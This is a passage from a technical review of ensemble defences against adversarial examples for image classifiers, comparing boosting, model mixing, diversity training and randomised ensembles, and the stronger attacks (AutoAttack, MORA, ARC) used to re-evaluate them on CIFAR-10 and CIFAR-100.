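Zhang and colleagues prove when this is achievable. For any weighting of the images, wrong classes and perturbations, some available network must vote for the correct class more often than for the paired wrong class, by at least a fixed amount. They also prove that no other boosting framework can guarantee the same result under a milder condition. An earlier method, RobBoost, has the stricter requirement that networks already resist every perturbation of an image at once with better-than-chance success.

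In its theoretical form, MRBoost repeatedly gives more weight to the perturbations that fooled the earlier networks, with the weight growing exponentially in the number of errors, and then finds the network with the lowest weighted error. After $T$ rounds, all the networks get an equal vote. The gap to the best possible margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but it also grows with the number of input values, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Since a margin can't exceed 1, the guarantee is uninformative until the ensemble has roughly 3,072² (about 9 million) networks, so only experiments can show how well a five-network version works.

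The practical version makes several substitutions. It replaces the count of errors with a smooth loss, the margin cross-entropy:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{MCE}}(g(x),y,y')=L(g(x),y)+L(-g(x),y')$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which raises the score of the correct class. The second is the cross-entropy on the negated scores, which lowers the score of the wrong class $y'$. The method uses PGD to find one bad perturbation per image instead of weighting all possible perturbations. This attack targets the sum of the finished networks and the new one, but only the new network learns from it. Each new network starts from the weights of the previous one.

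Zhang and colleagues compared the result with two larger models on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 networks as members. One was five ResNet-18s trained end to end as a single wide network, and the other was a much deeper ResNet with slightly more weights (58 million against 56 million). All scores are for 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Model | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Five ResNet-18s trained as one wide network | 82.61% | 51.73% |
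| One deeper ResNet | 82.67% | 52.32% |
| RobBoost, five networks | 82.78% | 53.28% |
| MRBoost, first network only | 81.34% | 51.92% |
| MRBoost, two networks | 84.97% | 52.97% |
| MRBoost, five networks | 86.16% | 54.42% |

Boosting beat the deeper network by 2.1 points under attack and 3.5 points on clean inputs. The second network provided about three quarters of the clean gain, while each added network raised robust accuracy by about a point or less, and the fifth added only 0.16 points.

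Some of the robust gain comes from the new loss rather than from having several networks. The boosted networks used that loss, while the two larger models used ordinary adversarial training. On a single ResNet-18, changing the loss alone raised PGD accuracy from 50.95% to 51.86%. If a larger network benefits about as much, the loss accounts for nearly half of the boosted networks' advantage over the deeper model.

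The choice of attack is a bigger concern, because Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on single networks but tested the boosted ensembles only with 20-step PGD. In their experiments on a Wide ResNet, ordinary adversarial training scored 54.12% under 20-step PGD and 50.13% under AutoAttack. Another method, which reweights training images by difficulty, dropped from 58.99% to 44.04%. I wouldn't put much weight on a 2-point advantage under PGD alone.

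Their wide baseline also fits poorly with the DeepMind result. Training five networks end to end on attacks against their combined output is essentially joint adversarial training, and it reached 51.73%, less than a point above one ResNet-18. In the DeepMind experiment, training two members jointly added 7 or 8 points.

Differences in architecture, training length and baseline quality could all contribute, as could the way the members' outputs are combined. Zhang and colleagues average raw scores, so every member receives the same error signal from the combined output. Averaging probabilities instead sends more of the correction to the member that is already doing well. If the benefit of joint training comes from specialisation, averaging raw scores might lose much of it, but neither paper tests this.

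### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

A developer can also combine finished networks that are good at different things. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, pair an ordinary network, which is accurate on unaltered images and has almost no robustness, with an adversarially trained one. The aim is to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. If $g_c$ and $h_c$ are the probabilities that the ordinary and the robust network give class $c$, the mixture is

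$$f_c(x)=\log\left((1-\alpha)\,g_c(x)+\alpha\,h_c(x)\right), \qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1 .$$

The logarithm does not change which class scores highest. Bai and colleagues also replace the ordinary network's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for every other, because under attack the network is often as confident in its errors as in its correct answers on clean images.

Suppose an attack has pushed the ordinary network to a wrong class $w$. The correct class then gets $\alpha h_y$ and the wrong class gets $(1-\alpha)+\alpha h_w$, so the mixture stays correct against that class if

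$$h_y-h_w>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} .$$

With α = 0.8, the robust network has to favour the correct class by more than 0.25. On clean images, the ordinary network corrects the robust network's mistake if the robust network prefers the wrong class by less than 0.25. Mixing therefore works if the robust network is confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in a wide range of published robust models, on both clean and attacked images.

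MixedNUTS standardises the robust network's scores, pushes the small ones towards zero, and raises the rest to a power, which widens large margins between scores and narrows small ones. A search over 512 combinations chooses the transformation's three parameters, setting α for each combination so that the robust network keeps a large enough margin on a chosen share of the attacked images it gets right (98.5% for the CIFAR datasets). The search takes seconds on a laptop, after one long attack on about 1,000 images, and the networks need no further training.

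On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues started from the most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time. Mixing it with an ordinary network raised clean accuracy from about 93.3% to 95.19% and lowered robust accuracy from 71.07% to 69.71%. The trade-off was better on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rose by 7.86 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.87 points. On ImageNet, the clean error rate fell by 12% in relative terms and the robust error rate rose by 2.6%. Bai and colleagues used versions of AutoAttack modified for this defence, because the ordinary network's 0-or-1 output has no useful gradient.

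Robust accuracy fell on all three datasets, as the inequality suggests. If an attack fools the ordinary network, the mixture can be right only if the robust network is right by a large enough margin. MixedNUTS therefore has a different aim from the DeepMind study. It uses a second network to raise clean accuracy, with a small loss of robustness and as little as 25% more computation per prediction.

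Bai and colleagues also trained a single robust network of the same total size as a MixedNUTS pair and found that it was no better than the smaller original on clean or attacked images. They attributed this to a training schedule that did not suit the larger network. The same objection applies to the other two studies, because Grefenstette and colleagues kept the base network's settings for the wider one, and Zhang and colleagues used the same schedule for every model. All three studies may therefore underestimate how well a single large network can perform.

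### What a well-trained single network can reach

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much data a larger robust network needs. They adversarially trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss to a formula. For perfect synthetic data it reads

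$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Making the network bigger shrinks only the first term. With good synthetic data, the cheapest way to lower the loss is to increase $N$ and $D$ at roughly the same rate.

The earlier comparisons doubled or quintupled the network and trained it on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The fitted formula covers a regime with far more data, so it can't be applied to them directly, but it suggests why the extra weights helped so little. It doesn't settle whether an ensemble has a real advantage or just works better when there is too little data.

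The 2023 record for robust accuracy was 71.07%, set by a single network with a modified Wide ResNet architecture. A standard Wide ResNet with 267 million weights had reached 70.69%, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that it was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, a network with 79 million weights, trained on more synthetic images, reached 71.59%. With a larger budget, a single network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, which required 300 million synthetic images and over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

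They expect further scaling to yield little. Their formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited resources, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations. Part of the limit comes from the attack, which sometimes alters an image so much that its label no longer fits. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best network. Their results imply an average human accuracy of about 90% on the whole attacked test set, assuming people would get all the other images right. The sample is too small to determine the ceiling precisely, but a result of 95% from an ensemble on this benchmark would be suspect.

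The 73.71% network was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard in April 2026. The same network with MeanSparse, an operation added after training to remove small variations in the network's internal signals, was second. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack that replaces the operation's unhelpful gradient with an approximation reduced this to 73.10%. A smaller network from Bartoldson and colleagues was third. All three entries are single models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, also ranks the 73.71% network first and puts the 70.69% network fifth. MixedNUTS, at 69.71%, would therefore rank sixth at best.

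Combinations of models do better on CIFAR-100. In April 2026, MixedNUTS ranked third on RobustBench, behind two single networks. Its robust accuracy was about 41.8%, compared with best known robust accuracies of 42.66% and 42.25% for the two networks, but its clean accuracy was around 83%, compared with about 75% for both networks. A developer who also cares about clean accuracy would probably choose MixedNUTS.

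These rankings do not show that joint training fails at scale. The DeepMind and MRBoost ensembles are much smaller than the leading networks and were trained without the synthetic data those networks used, so their scores of 50% to 55% are not comparable with the leading network's 73.71%. A fair test would give a jointly trained ensemble and a single network the same budget, let each use its best balance of size and data, and run AutoAttack on both. The leading network also combines models to some extent, because the weights RobustBench tested are a running average over many successive versions of the network from one training run.

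## Can the members of an ensemble be trained to fail on different inputs?

In the DeepMind experiment, joint adversarial training turned the members into specialists as a side effect. Diversity training adds a loss term that directly rewards differences between members. Most of these methods also drop adversarial training because it lowers clean accuracy, so their robustness has to come from the differences between members.

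Four methods published between 2019 and 2021 try to train members to fail on different inputs. GAL diversifies the members' gradients, ADP diversifies their wrong answers, and DVERGE diversifies the non-robust features they rely on. TRS diversifies their gradients and also limits how fast those gradients change. Stronger attacks later removed most of the robustness originally measured for these methods. DVERGE kept the most, but only at a small perturbation budget.

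That budget is ε = 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm, so the attacker can change each pixel value by at most about 2.5 levels out of 255. The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about three times as large. Most of the ensembles below combine three, five or eight ResNet-20s, which are small 20-layer networks.

### Different gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi turned the cosine similarity between members' gradients into a training loss, the gradient alignment loss (GAL). If $g_1,\dots,g_N$ are the gradients of the members' losses with respect to the input, then

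$$\mathrm{GAL}=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\left(\cos(g_a,g_b)\right).$$

GAL is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine among all pairs of gradients, so training pushes hardest on the two members whose gradients agree most. The full loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus 0.5 times GAL. Two gradients can point in exactly opposite directions, but three or more can't all be opposite to one another. The squared length of a sum of $N$ unit vectors is never negative, so the largest pairwise cosine is at least $-1/(N-1)$, or −0.25 for the five members used in the experiments.

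The tests used only transferred attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, an ordinary ensemble of ResNet-20s had 8.6% accuracy under the worst of five attacks, and the GAL ensemble had 50.0%. GAL lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. Ensemble adversarial training did better than GAL on both measures, with 65.9% under the worst attack and 87.9% clean accuracy. Combining the two methods raised accuracy under the worst attack to 71.3%.

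Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, got very different results when they ran white-box attacks on GAL ensembles. A five-member ensemble had 32.2% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and 0.5% at ε = 0.03, and a three-member ensemble had only 9.3% at ε = 0.01. More than 80% of adversarial examples transferred between two of the three members, so the loss had not trained that pair to fail on different inputs.

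Diverse gradients can also make the robustness test less reliable. Suppose two members have gradients of equal length in opposite directions. The gradient of their average is zero, so a gradient-based attack on the average has no direction to move in, although a small change may still fool the ensemble. A GAL ensemble can therefore score well against a weak white-box attack partly because the attack gets stuck.

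### Different wrong answers

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) works on the members' outputs. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, wanted every member to keep the correct class on top, so they made the members differ only in how they spread the remaining probability over the wrong classes. For each member, they remove the correct class from its vector of probabilities and rescale what is left to length 1. These vectors become the columns of a matrix $\tilde M$, and the diversity is

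$$\mathbb{ED}=\det\left(\tilde M^{\top}\tilde M\right),$$

the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 1 if the vectors are mutually orthogonal and 0 if two members spread their remaining probability in the same way. The training loss is the sum of the members' cross-entropies minus

$$a\,\mathcal H(F)+b\,\log\mathbb{ED},$$

where $\mathcal H(F)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction $F$, and the main experiments set $a=2$ and $b=0.5$.

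The entropy term is necessary. Pang and colleagues prove that without it the loss is lowest when each member gives the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves nothing to diversify. With both terms, three members and ten classes, each member ideally gives some probability to three of the nine wrong classes and none to the other six, and no two members share a wrong class. If the correct class gets 0.7, for example, each member gives 0.1 to each of its own three wrong classes. (The optimum for their settings is lower, at about 0.59 for the correct class.)

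ADP improved the clean accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-20s from 93.2% to 93.4%, although each member became a little worse by itself. Pang and colleagues reported that accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 rose from 23.4% to 48.4%.

The loss gives little reason to expect this result, because it is computed only on unaltered training images, where it rewards members for disagreeing about the wrong classes. Members can disagree about the second most likely class for an unaltered image and still all move towards the same wrong class after a small change to it. Yang and colleagues found that 60% to 70% of the attacks on one ADP member also fooled another.

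The attack was also too weak. It took ten steps of size ε/10 from a random starting point, so no pixel value could move more than ε from that point. If the random start lowers a value by the full 0.01 and the most damaging change is to raise it by 0.01, the attack has to move the value by 0.02 but can move it by only 0.01, so it ends at the original value. The ordinary ensemble's 23.4% was already a sign of this, because Yang and colleagues measured 1.1% on an ordinary ensemble of the same kind using 50 steps of size ε/5.

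Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues included ADP among the thirteen defences they re-evaluated in 2020. They kept ε at 0.01 and strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack on ADP at ε = 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As first reported | 48.4% |
| Larger steps | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Repeated attempts | 7% |
| A second kind of attack | 0% |

An attack has converged when more steps and attempts no longer find new errors. Here the defence was the same in every row, and each extension of the attack found many more errors, so the 48.4% mostly measured how early the original attack stopped.

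### Different non-robust features

DVERGE, the method of Yang and colleagues, tries to isolate the non-robust features that one member relies on and then trains the other members not to rely on them in the same way. After ordinary training of all the members, each further step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images $x$ and a second, unrelated batch $x_s$ with labels $y_s$.
2. For each member $j$, start from $x_s$ and search within a budget for an image $x'_j$ that produces nearly the same activations as $x$ in a chosen layer of that member.
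3. Update each member $i$ on the images made for all the other members, using the labels $y_s$.

If $x$ shows a ship and $x_s$ shows a dog, then $x'_j$ still looks like a dog to a person, while member $j$ tends to classify it as a ship. The other members learn to call it a dog. The loss for member $i$ is

$$\sum_{j\neq i}L\left(f_i(x'_j),\,y_s\right).$$

DVERGE resembles adversarial training, but no member trains on attacks against itself. Each member can therefore keep some non-robust features, and the clean accuracy they bring, as long as they differ from the other members' features. Every member also changes in response to the others, unlike the frozen networks in ensemble adversarial training.

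The method reduced transfer. With three members, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member at ε = 0.03 also fooled another. The method also raised accuracy against attacks on the whole ensemble. The table shows results for eight ResNet-20s, averaged over three training runs. To test transferred attacks, Yang and colleagues used ordinary ensembles to make 30 altered versions of each image, and counted the image as correct only if the defended ensemble classified all 30 correctly.

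| Eight members, trained with | Clean | Transferred, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.4% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

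DVERGE does far better than the two earlier methods, and its clean accuracy is almost 12 points higher than that of adversarial training. But adversarial training is more robust in every attack column, and at the standard budget the white-box gap is 38 points. DVERGE did better only against weak transferred attacks, scoring 85.2% to adversarial training's 78.2% at ε = 0.01.

The transferred attacks in the table came from ordinary ensembles. An attacker who knows the defence can train a copy with the same method and use it as the surrogate. Attacks from such copies cut the accuracy of the eight-member DVERGE ensemble at ε = 0.03 from 65.0% to 32.0%, and the GAL ensemble's from 21.7% to 5.4%. Some of the gain against black-box attacks therefore depends on the attacker not knowing which defence is in use.

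The budget in step 2 controls a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness to transferred attacks. With three members, raising it from 0.03 to 0.07 increased accuracy under transferred attacks from 4.2% to 53.2% but reduced clean accuracy from 92.9% to 91.4%. With five members and the larger budget, some pairs were still very vulnerable to transferred attacks, and 79% of the adversarial examples for one member fooled another. The loss sums the errors over all pairs, so training can lower the total while a few pairs still fail on many of the same inputs.

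Some of the robustness may come from the members themselves rather than from the differences between them. Yang and colleagues compared matching activations in early layers with matching them in late layers. Attacks transferred less between members when the method used late layers, but using early layers made each member harder to fool by itself and produced more robust ensembles. By default the method picks a layer at random in each pass through the data, to get some of both effects.

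### Gradients that stay different

GAL makes the models' gradients differ at the original image, but an attack moves away from that image. *TRS* (2021) analyses when the initial difference still protects the second model after the move. It calls a model β-smooth if the gradient of its loss changes by at most β times the distance moved. If an attack on one model moves by ε in a direction orthogonal to the other model's gradient, the other model's loss can rise by at most about $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. This bound is useful only when β is small, because with a large β the gradient can change direction after a tiny step, and the initial angle between the gradients then gives almost no protection.

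The paper's main theorem limits how often an attack of ℓ2 size ε can push two models $F$ and $G$ to the same wrong class, chosen by the attacker:

$$\Pr(\text{both fooled})\le\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on unaltered images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen class, $B$ is the largest gradient length, and $S$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two gradients at any input. The bound holds only if ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive.

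The formula also suggests that gradient angles matter less than gradient lengths. Going from identical gradients ($S=1$) to orthogonal ones ($S=0$) lowers the bracket from 2 to about 1.71, which shrinks the term by only 15%, whereas halving the gradient length $B$ halves it. A single network can also have short, slowly changing gradients, so much of this protection doesn't require an ensemble.

Transferability reduced smooth (TRS) training adds both ingredients to the ordinary loss. For each pair of members it adds

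$$\lambda_a\left|\cos(g_F,g_G)\right|+\lambda_b\max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\left(\|\nabla\ell_F(\hat x)\|_2+\|\nabla\ell_G(\hat x)\|_2\right).$$

The first term uses the absolute value of the cosine between gradients, so it is lowest when they are orthogonal, whereas GAL is lower still when they point in opposite directions. The second term searches near each image for the point where the gradients are longest and shortens them there.

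The ablation, which removes parts of the method, supports the theory. At ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a version with only the cosine term had 0.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD. A version that also shortened the gradients, but only at the training images, reached 15.7%. The full method reached 50.5%, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE, 9.0% for ADP and 8.3% for GAL. The cosine-only version had 56.1% accuracy against a single-step attack with twice the budget, so its failure under PGD is a sign of gradient masking.

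The full method's white-box accuracy dropped to 15.1% at ε = 0.02, so its white-box robustness is also limited to small perturbations. It did better against transferred attacks, with more than 25% accuracy at ε = 0.06, where every other ensemble in the comparison was below 6%.

### An attack that weighs the members

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) showed that AutoAttack often gives unreliable scores for diverse ensembles, for two reasons. Most of these ensembles average probabilities, which leaves very confident members with almost no gradient. The members' gradients also partly cancel, as in the GAL example above.

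Their attack, the model-reweighing attack (MORA), gives each member its own weight at every step. Let $p_y$ be the probability that a member gives the correct class and $p_r$ the highest probability it gives a wrong class. If the member is already wrong, its weight is zero, since fooling it further is usually a waste of the budget. Otherwise the weight is proportional to

$$p_r\,(1+p_y-p_r),$$

which measures how much the ensemble's margin would change if the attack changed this member's scores. A member with $p_y=0.6$ and $p_r=0.3$ gets a value of 0.39. One with $p_y=0.99$ and $p_r=0.01$ gets about 0.02, so the attack leans almost entirely on the first member.

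MORA then forms the weighted sum of the members' raw scores and mixes it with the ensemble's output. It rescales both parts by their margins to keep the gradient from vanishing, and maximises the cross-entropy of the mixture. In a test on ensembles of eight models, the attack often succeeded after fooling only three. An attacker must fool most of the members to defeat a majority vote, but not to defeat an average of probabilities.

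The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.01. The ensemble averages its members' probabilities in the first three columns of results and their raw scores in the last. Yu and colleagues trained the TRS ensembles from the published code because no trained models were available.

| Method and number of members | 500-step PGD | AutoAttack | MORA | MORA, raw scores averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
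| ADP, 8 | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| GAL, 3 | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GAL, 8 | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 30.7% |
| DVERGE, 3 | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% | 36.8% |
| DVERGE, 8 | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% | 60.5% |
| TRS, 3 | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% | 12.1% |
| TRS, 8 | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% | 18.2% |

PGD overstated the eight-member GAL ensemble's accuracy by 26 points compared with MORA, and AutoAttack overstated it by 10. MORA also needed fewer steps, reducing the ensemble's accuracy as much in 31 steps as AutoAttack's gradient attacks did in 500.

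DVERGE with eight members is the exception, because its accuracy barely changed between attacks. This suggests that most of that accuracy is real at this perturbation budget. At ε = 0.02, however, Yu and colleagues found that most of the ensemble defences had accuracy at or near zero on CIFAR-10. DVERGE is the only one of the four whose loss directly trains members on attacked images with their correct labels, which may explain why its accuracy held up better than diversity does.

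The TRS result is harder to interpret. The reproduced ensembles had only 69% to 73% clean accuracy, while *TRS* describes the loss of clean accuracy as negligible. A different balance between the loss terms or a problem in the reproduction could explain this gap. The drop from 50.5% to 7.6% therefore doesn't measure the effect of a better attack alone. Robust accuracy under PGD was already only 14.0% for the reproduced three-member ensemble.

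How an ensemble combines its members also affects the result. Averaging raw scores instead of probabilities raised the three-member DVERGE ensemble's accuracy under MORA from 25.3% to 36.8%, with no change to the weights. The original ensembles all averaged probabilities, which made them both easier to fool and harder to test. Drawing one member at random instead has similar problems. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports that *ARC*, an attack designed for random draws, beat AutoAttack's version of PGD on ADP, DVERGE and TRS members, by wide margins for the last two.

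### Adding diversity to adversarial training

None of the four methods provides useful white-box robustness at the standard budget without adversarial training. Adding them to adversarial training could still be worthwhile if making already robust members differ from one another increased robustness further.

Pang and colleagues reported such a gain for ADP. At ε = 0.02, an ensemble with PGD adversarial training had 32.8% accuracy under PGD, and adding ADP to the same training gave 36.2%. But they used the ten-step attack that had failed to converge on ADP alone, so the 3.4-point difference is weak evidence.

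DVERGE has been tested more thoroughly in this role. In the table of eight-member ensembles above, adding it to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 85.0% but lowered white-box accuracy at the standard budget of ε = 0.03 from 48.9% to 40.8%. Yang and colleagues describe this as a competition for capacity, in which a member that uses more of its weights for diverse non-robust features has fewer left for robust ones. The combination did help against small white-box changes and most transferred attacks.

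Yu and colleagues re-tested the combined method with MORA at ε = 0.03. Robust accuracy was 42.7% with three members, 40.8% with five and 39.4% with eight, while clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7%. They conclude that larger ensembles can harm robustness, but the makeup of the loss is a simpler explanation. Each member's loss contains one adversarial training term, plus one DVERGE term for each of the other members, so the ratio is one to two with three members and one to seven with eight. Yang and colleagues had already pointed this out. When they halved the weight on the DVERGE terms for eight members, robustness at large budgets rose and clean accuracy fell. The decline in robustness therefore reflects an increasing emphasis on clean accuracy, not necessarily a harm from ensemble size.

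Adversarial training also made the test results more reliable. For the combined ensembles that average probabilities, MORA and AutoAttack agreed to within about 0.1 points, and PGD's results were only 1 to 2 points higher. The very large disagreements between attacks occur mainly in ensembles whose members were not adversarially trained.

Adding members helped little on its own in these experiments. With adversarial training and no diversity term, increasing the ensemble from three members to eight raised white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 from 48.2% to 48.9%. This agrees with the DeepMind result, where four jointly trained members were no more robust than two.

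Deng and Mu (2023) prove in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* that, under certain conditions on the classifiers, an ensemble of adversarially trained classifiers makes fewer errors than a single one on a set of challenging examples. This does not guarantee fewer errors over the whole test set.

Deng and Mu's interactive global adversarial training (iGAT) makes adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and distributes the hard ones among the members by a probabilistic rule, so that different members learn to handle different examples. A further loss term targets the worst weaknesses of the individual members. Deng and Mu applied iGAT to several existing ensemble defences and reported improvements of up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under white-box and black-box attacks. They compared the ensembles with the same ensembles before iGAT, so the results show that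 dividing up the hard examples can improve an ensemble, but not that the ensemble beats a single network with as many weights and as much training.

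## Does picking a model at random for each input help?

A randomised ensemble draws one member at random for each input, so a prediction takes no more computation than with a single network. The attacker has to choose a perturbation without knowing which member will be drawn, which in theory can make the ensemble more robust than its best member. But the best-known gain, 13 points on CIFAR-10, disappeared under an attack designed for random draws.

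### Expected robust accuracy

Suppose a randomised ensemble uses member $f_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, whatever the input. Its accuracy on an altered image is the total probability of the members that still classify the image correctly. The attacker looks for the permitted change that makes this total as small as possible, so the expected robust accuracy is

$$A(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,\mathbb{1}\left[f_i(x+\delta)=y\right]\right],$$

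where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. More generally, *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) defines a randomised classifier as a function from inputs to probability distributions over the classes. An ordinary classifier is the special case that puts all the probability on one class.

Picking one of two members at random, each with probability 1/2, helps on an image where the attacker can fool either member but no single perturbation fools both. Either member alone scores 0 on this image, while the random choice scores 1/2 because any perturbation leaves at least one member correct. If the attacker can fool only the first member, the random choice still scores 1/2, which is worse than the 1 that the second member would score alone.

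*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a number line. Half the inputs belong to class −1 and lie at 0. The other half belong to class +1 and lie in equal numbers at −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −0.5, and the other predicts +1 only to the right of 0.5. Under attack, both are wrong on every input. Choosing between them by coin flip gives an accuracy of 1/4, because the attacker must move each input at 0 either left or right, and each direction fools only one classifier. The coin flip beats both classifiers, but always predicting −1 would do better, with an accuracy of 1/2 under any attack.

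An expected score of 1/2 also gives little protection if the attacker can try again. With a fresh draw each time, an altered image that fools one of two members has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, and a 99.9% chance in ten. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes removing the randomness by fixing a number of random draws in advance and taking a majority vote. With enough draws, the fixed classifier's loss under attack is closely related to that of the random one. (Randomised smoothing, which votes over many noisy copies of an input, is similar and has a provable guarantee.) However, voting needs several forward passes, so it loses the main practical advantage of a random draw.

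### The game-theoretic case for randomising

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, treat robustness as a game between a defender, who chooses a classifier, and an attacker, who chooses a perturbation for each input. They prove that if the attacker incurs a small penalty for moving inputs, two-class problems have no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of choices that neither player could improve by changing alone. The best attack moves only the inputs near the decision boundary. The defender's best reply is to change the predictions in the region those inputs left, and the attacker then needs a different attack.

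Their second theorem is about a defender who uses a classifier $h_1$ with probability α and a classifier $h_2$ otherwise. Here $h_1$ can be any classifier, and $h_2$ is the defender's best reply to the best attack on $h_1$. The attacker gains 1 for each error and loses λ for each input it moves. For every α between $\max(\lambda,1-\lambda)$ and 1, the mixture does strictly better against the best attack on the mixture than $h_1$ does against the best attack on $h_1$.

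This result depends on the penalty λ for altering an image. An attack that fools only $h_2$ succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$, which is less than λ, so the penalty exceeds the attacker's expected reward. With λ = 0.1, the theorem covers only mixtures that use $h_1$ more than 90% of the time, and this range shrinks to nothing as λ approaches zero. Standard benchmarks don't penalize the attacker for altering an image, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain on them. It also gives no minimum size for the gain.

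Meunier and colleagues later let the attacker randomise as well. They prove that the game then always has approximate equilibria, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. This is a reason to look for a random defence, but the proof considers all possible classifiers, which is very different from choosing between two trained networks.

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a training method called boosted adversarial training (BAT):

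1. Train a first network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Make adversarial examples against it from the training images.
3. Train a second network on those examples, without attacking the second network itself.
4. For each input, use the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the pair had 55% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy was 80% for the pair and 83% for the single network. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 40% for the pair and 26% for the single network. Pinot and colleagues adapted the attack to the random draw. Because the pair had only two members with known probabilities, they could compute the expectation exactly, whereas EoT usually estimates it from samples.

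### Why the average loss is the wrong target

This adapted PGD attack follows the gradient of the members' average loss. Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the average loss is a poor guide to the number of members an attack fools. For example, lowering the correct class's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 in a member that is already wrong adds 4.6 to that member's cross-entropy. In a two-class problem, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 in another member adds only 0.4 but produces a new error.

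The highest average loss can even occur where every member is correct. For example, two linear classifiers with weights $w_1=(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $w_2=(0.5,\,-0.5)$ are each correct on $x=(2,0)$ as long as their own score $w\cdot x$ is positive. The ℓ2 budget is 1.5, and the loss is two-class cross-entropy.

| Perturbation | Score of member 1 | Score of member 2 | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
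| (−1.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1 |
| (−1.06, −1.06) | −0.06 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1/2 |

The first perturbation has the highest average loss of any permitted perturbation, so an attack that maximises this loss perfectly will choose it, and the measured accuracy will be 1. The second perturbation has a lower average loss but fools one of the two members.

Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that when all the members are linear, each step of the adapted attack is the same as a PGD step against a single linear classifier whose weights are a blend of the members' weights. This classifier need not be in the ensemble, and an attack that fails against it may fool none of the members. Extra computation doesn't fix this. On a BAT pair of ResNet-20s, adding a random start and ten restarts raised the measured accuracy from 61.1% to 63.0%, although more attempts normally lower it. The restart procedure keeps the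 attempt with the highest average loss, which may not be the one that fools the most members.

A simple calculation also shows that 61.1% was too high. The first network in this pair had 45.7% robust accuracy alone and was picked with probability about 0.9. An attacker who ignores the second network can therefore reduce the pair's robust accuracy to at most 0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 51%.

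### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, called ARC (for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers"), goes through the members one by one:

1. Start with the member that has the highest probability.
2. Approximate that member by a linear model near the current image, and find the direction and distance to its nearest decision boundary.
3. If the boundary is within reach, add enough of that direction to the current perturbation to fool the member, and rescale the result to fit the limit on the step.
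4. Compute the ensemble's expected accuracy on the new image, and keep the change only if the accuracy has not risen.
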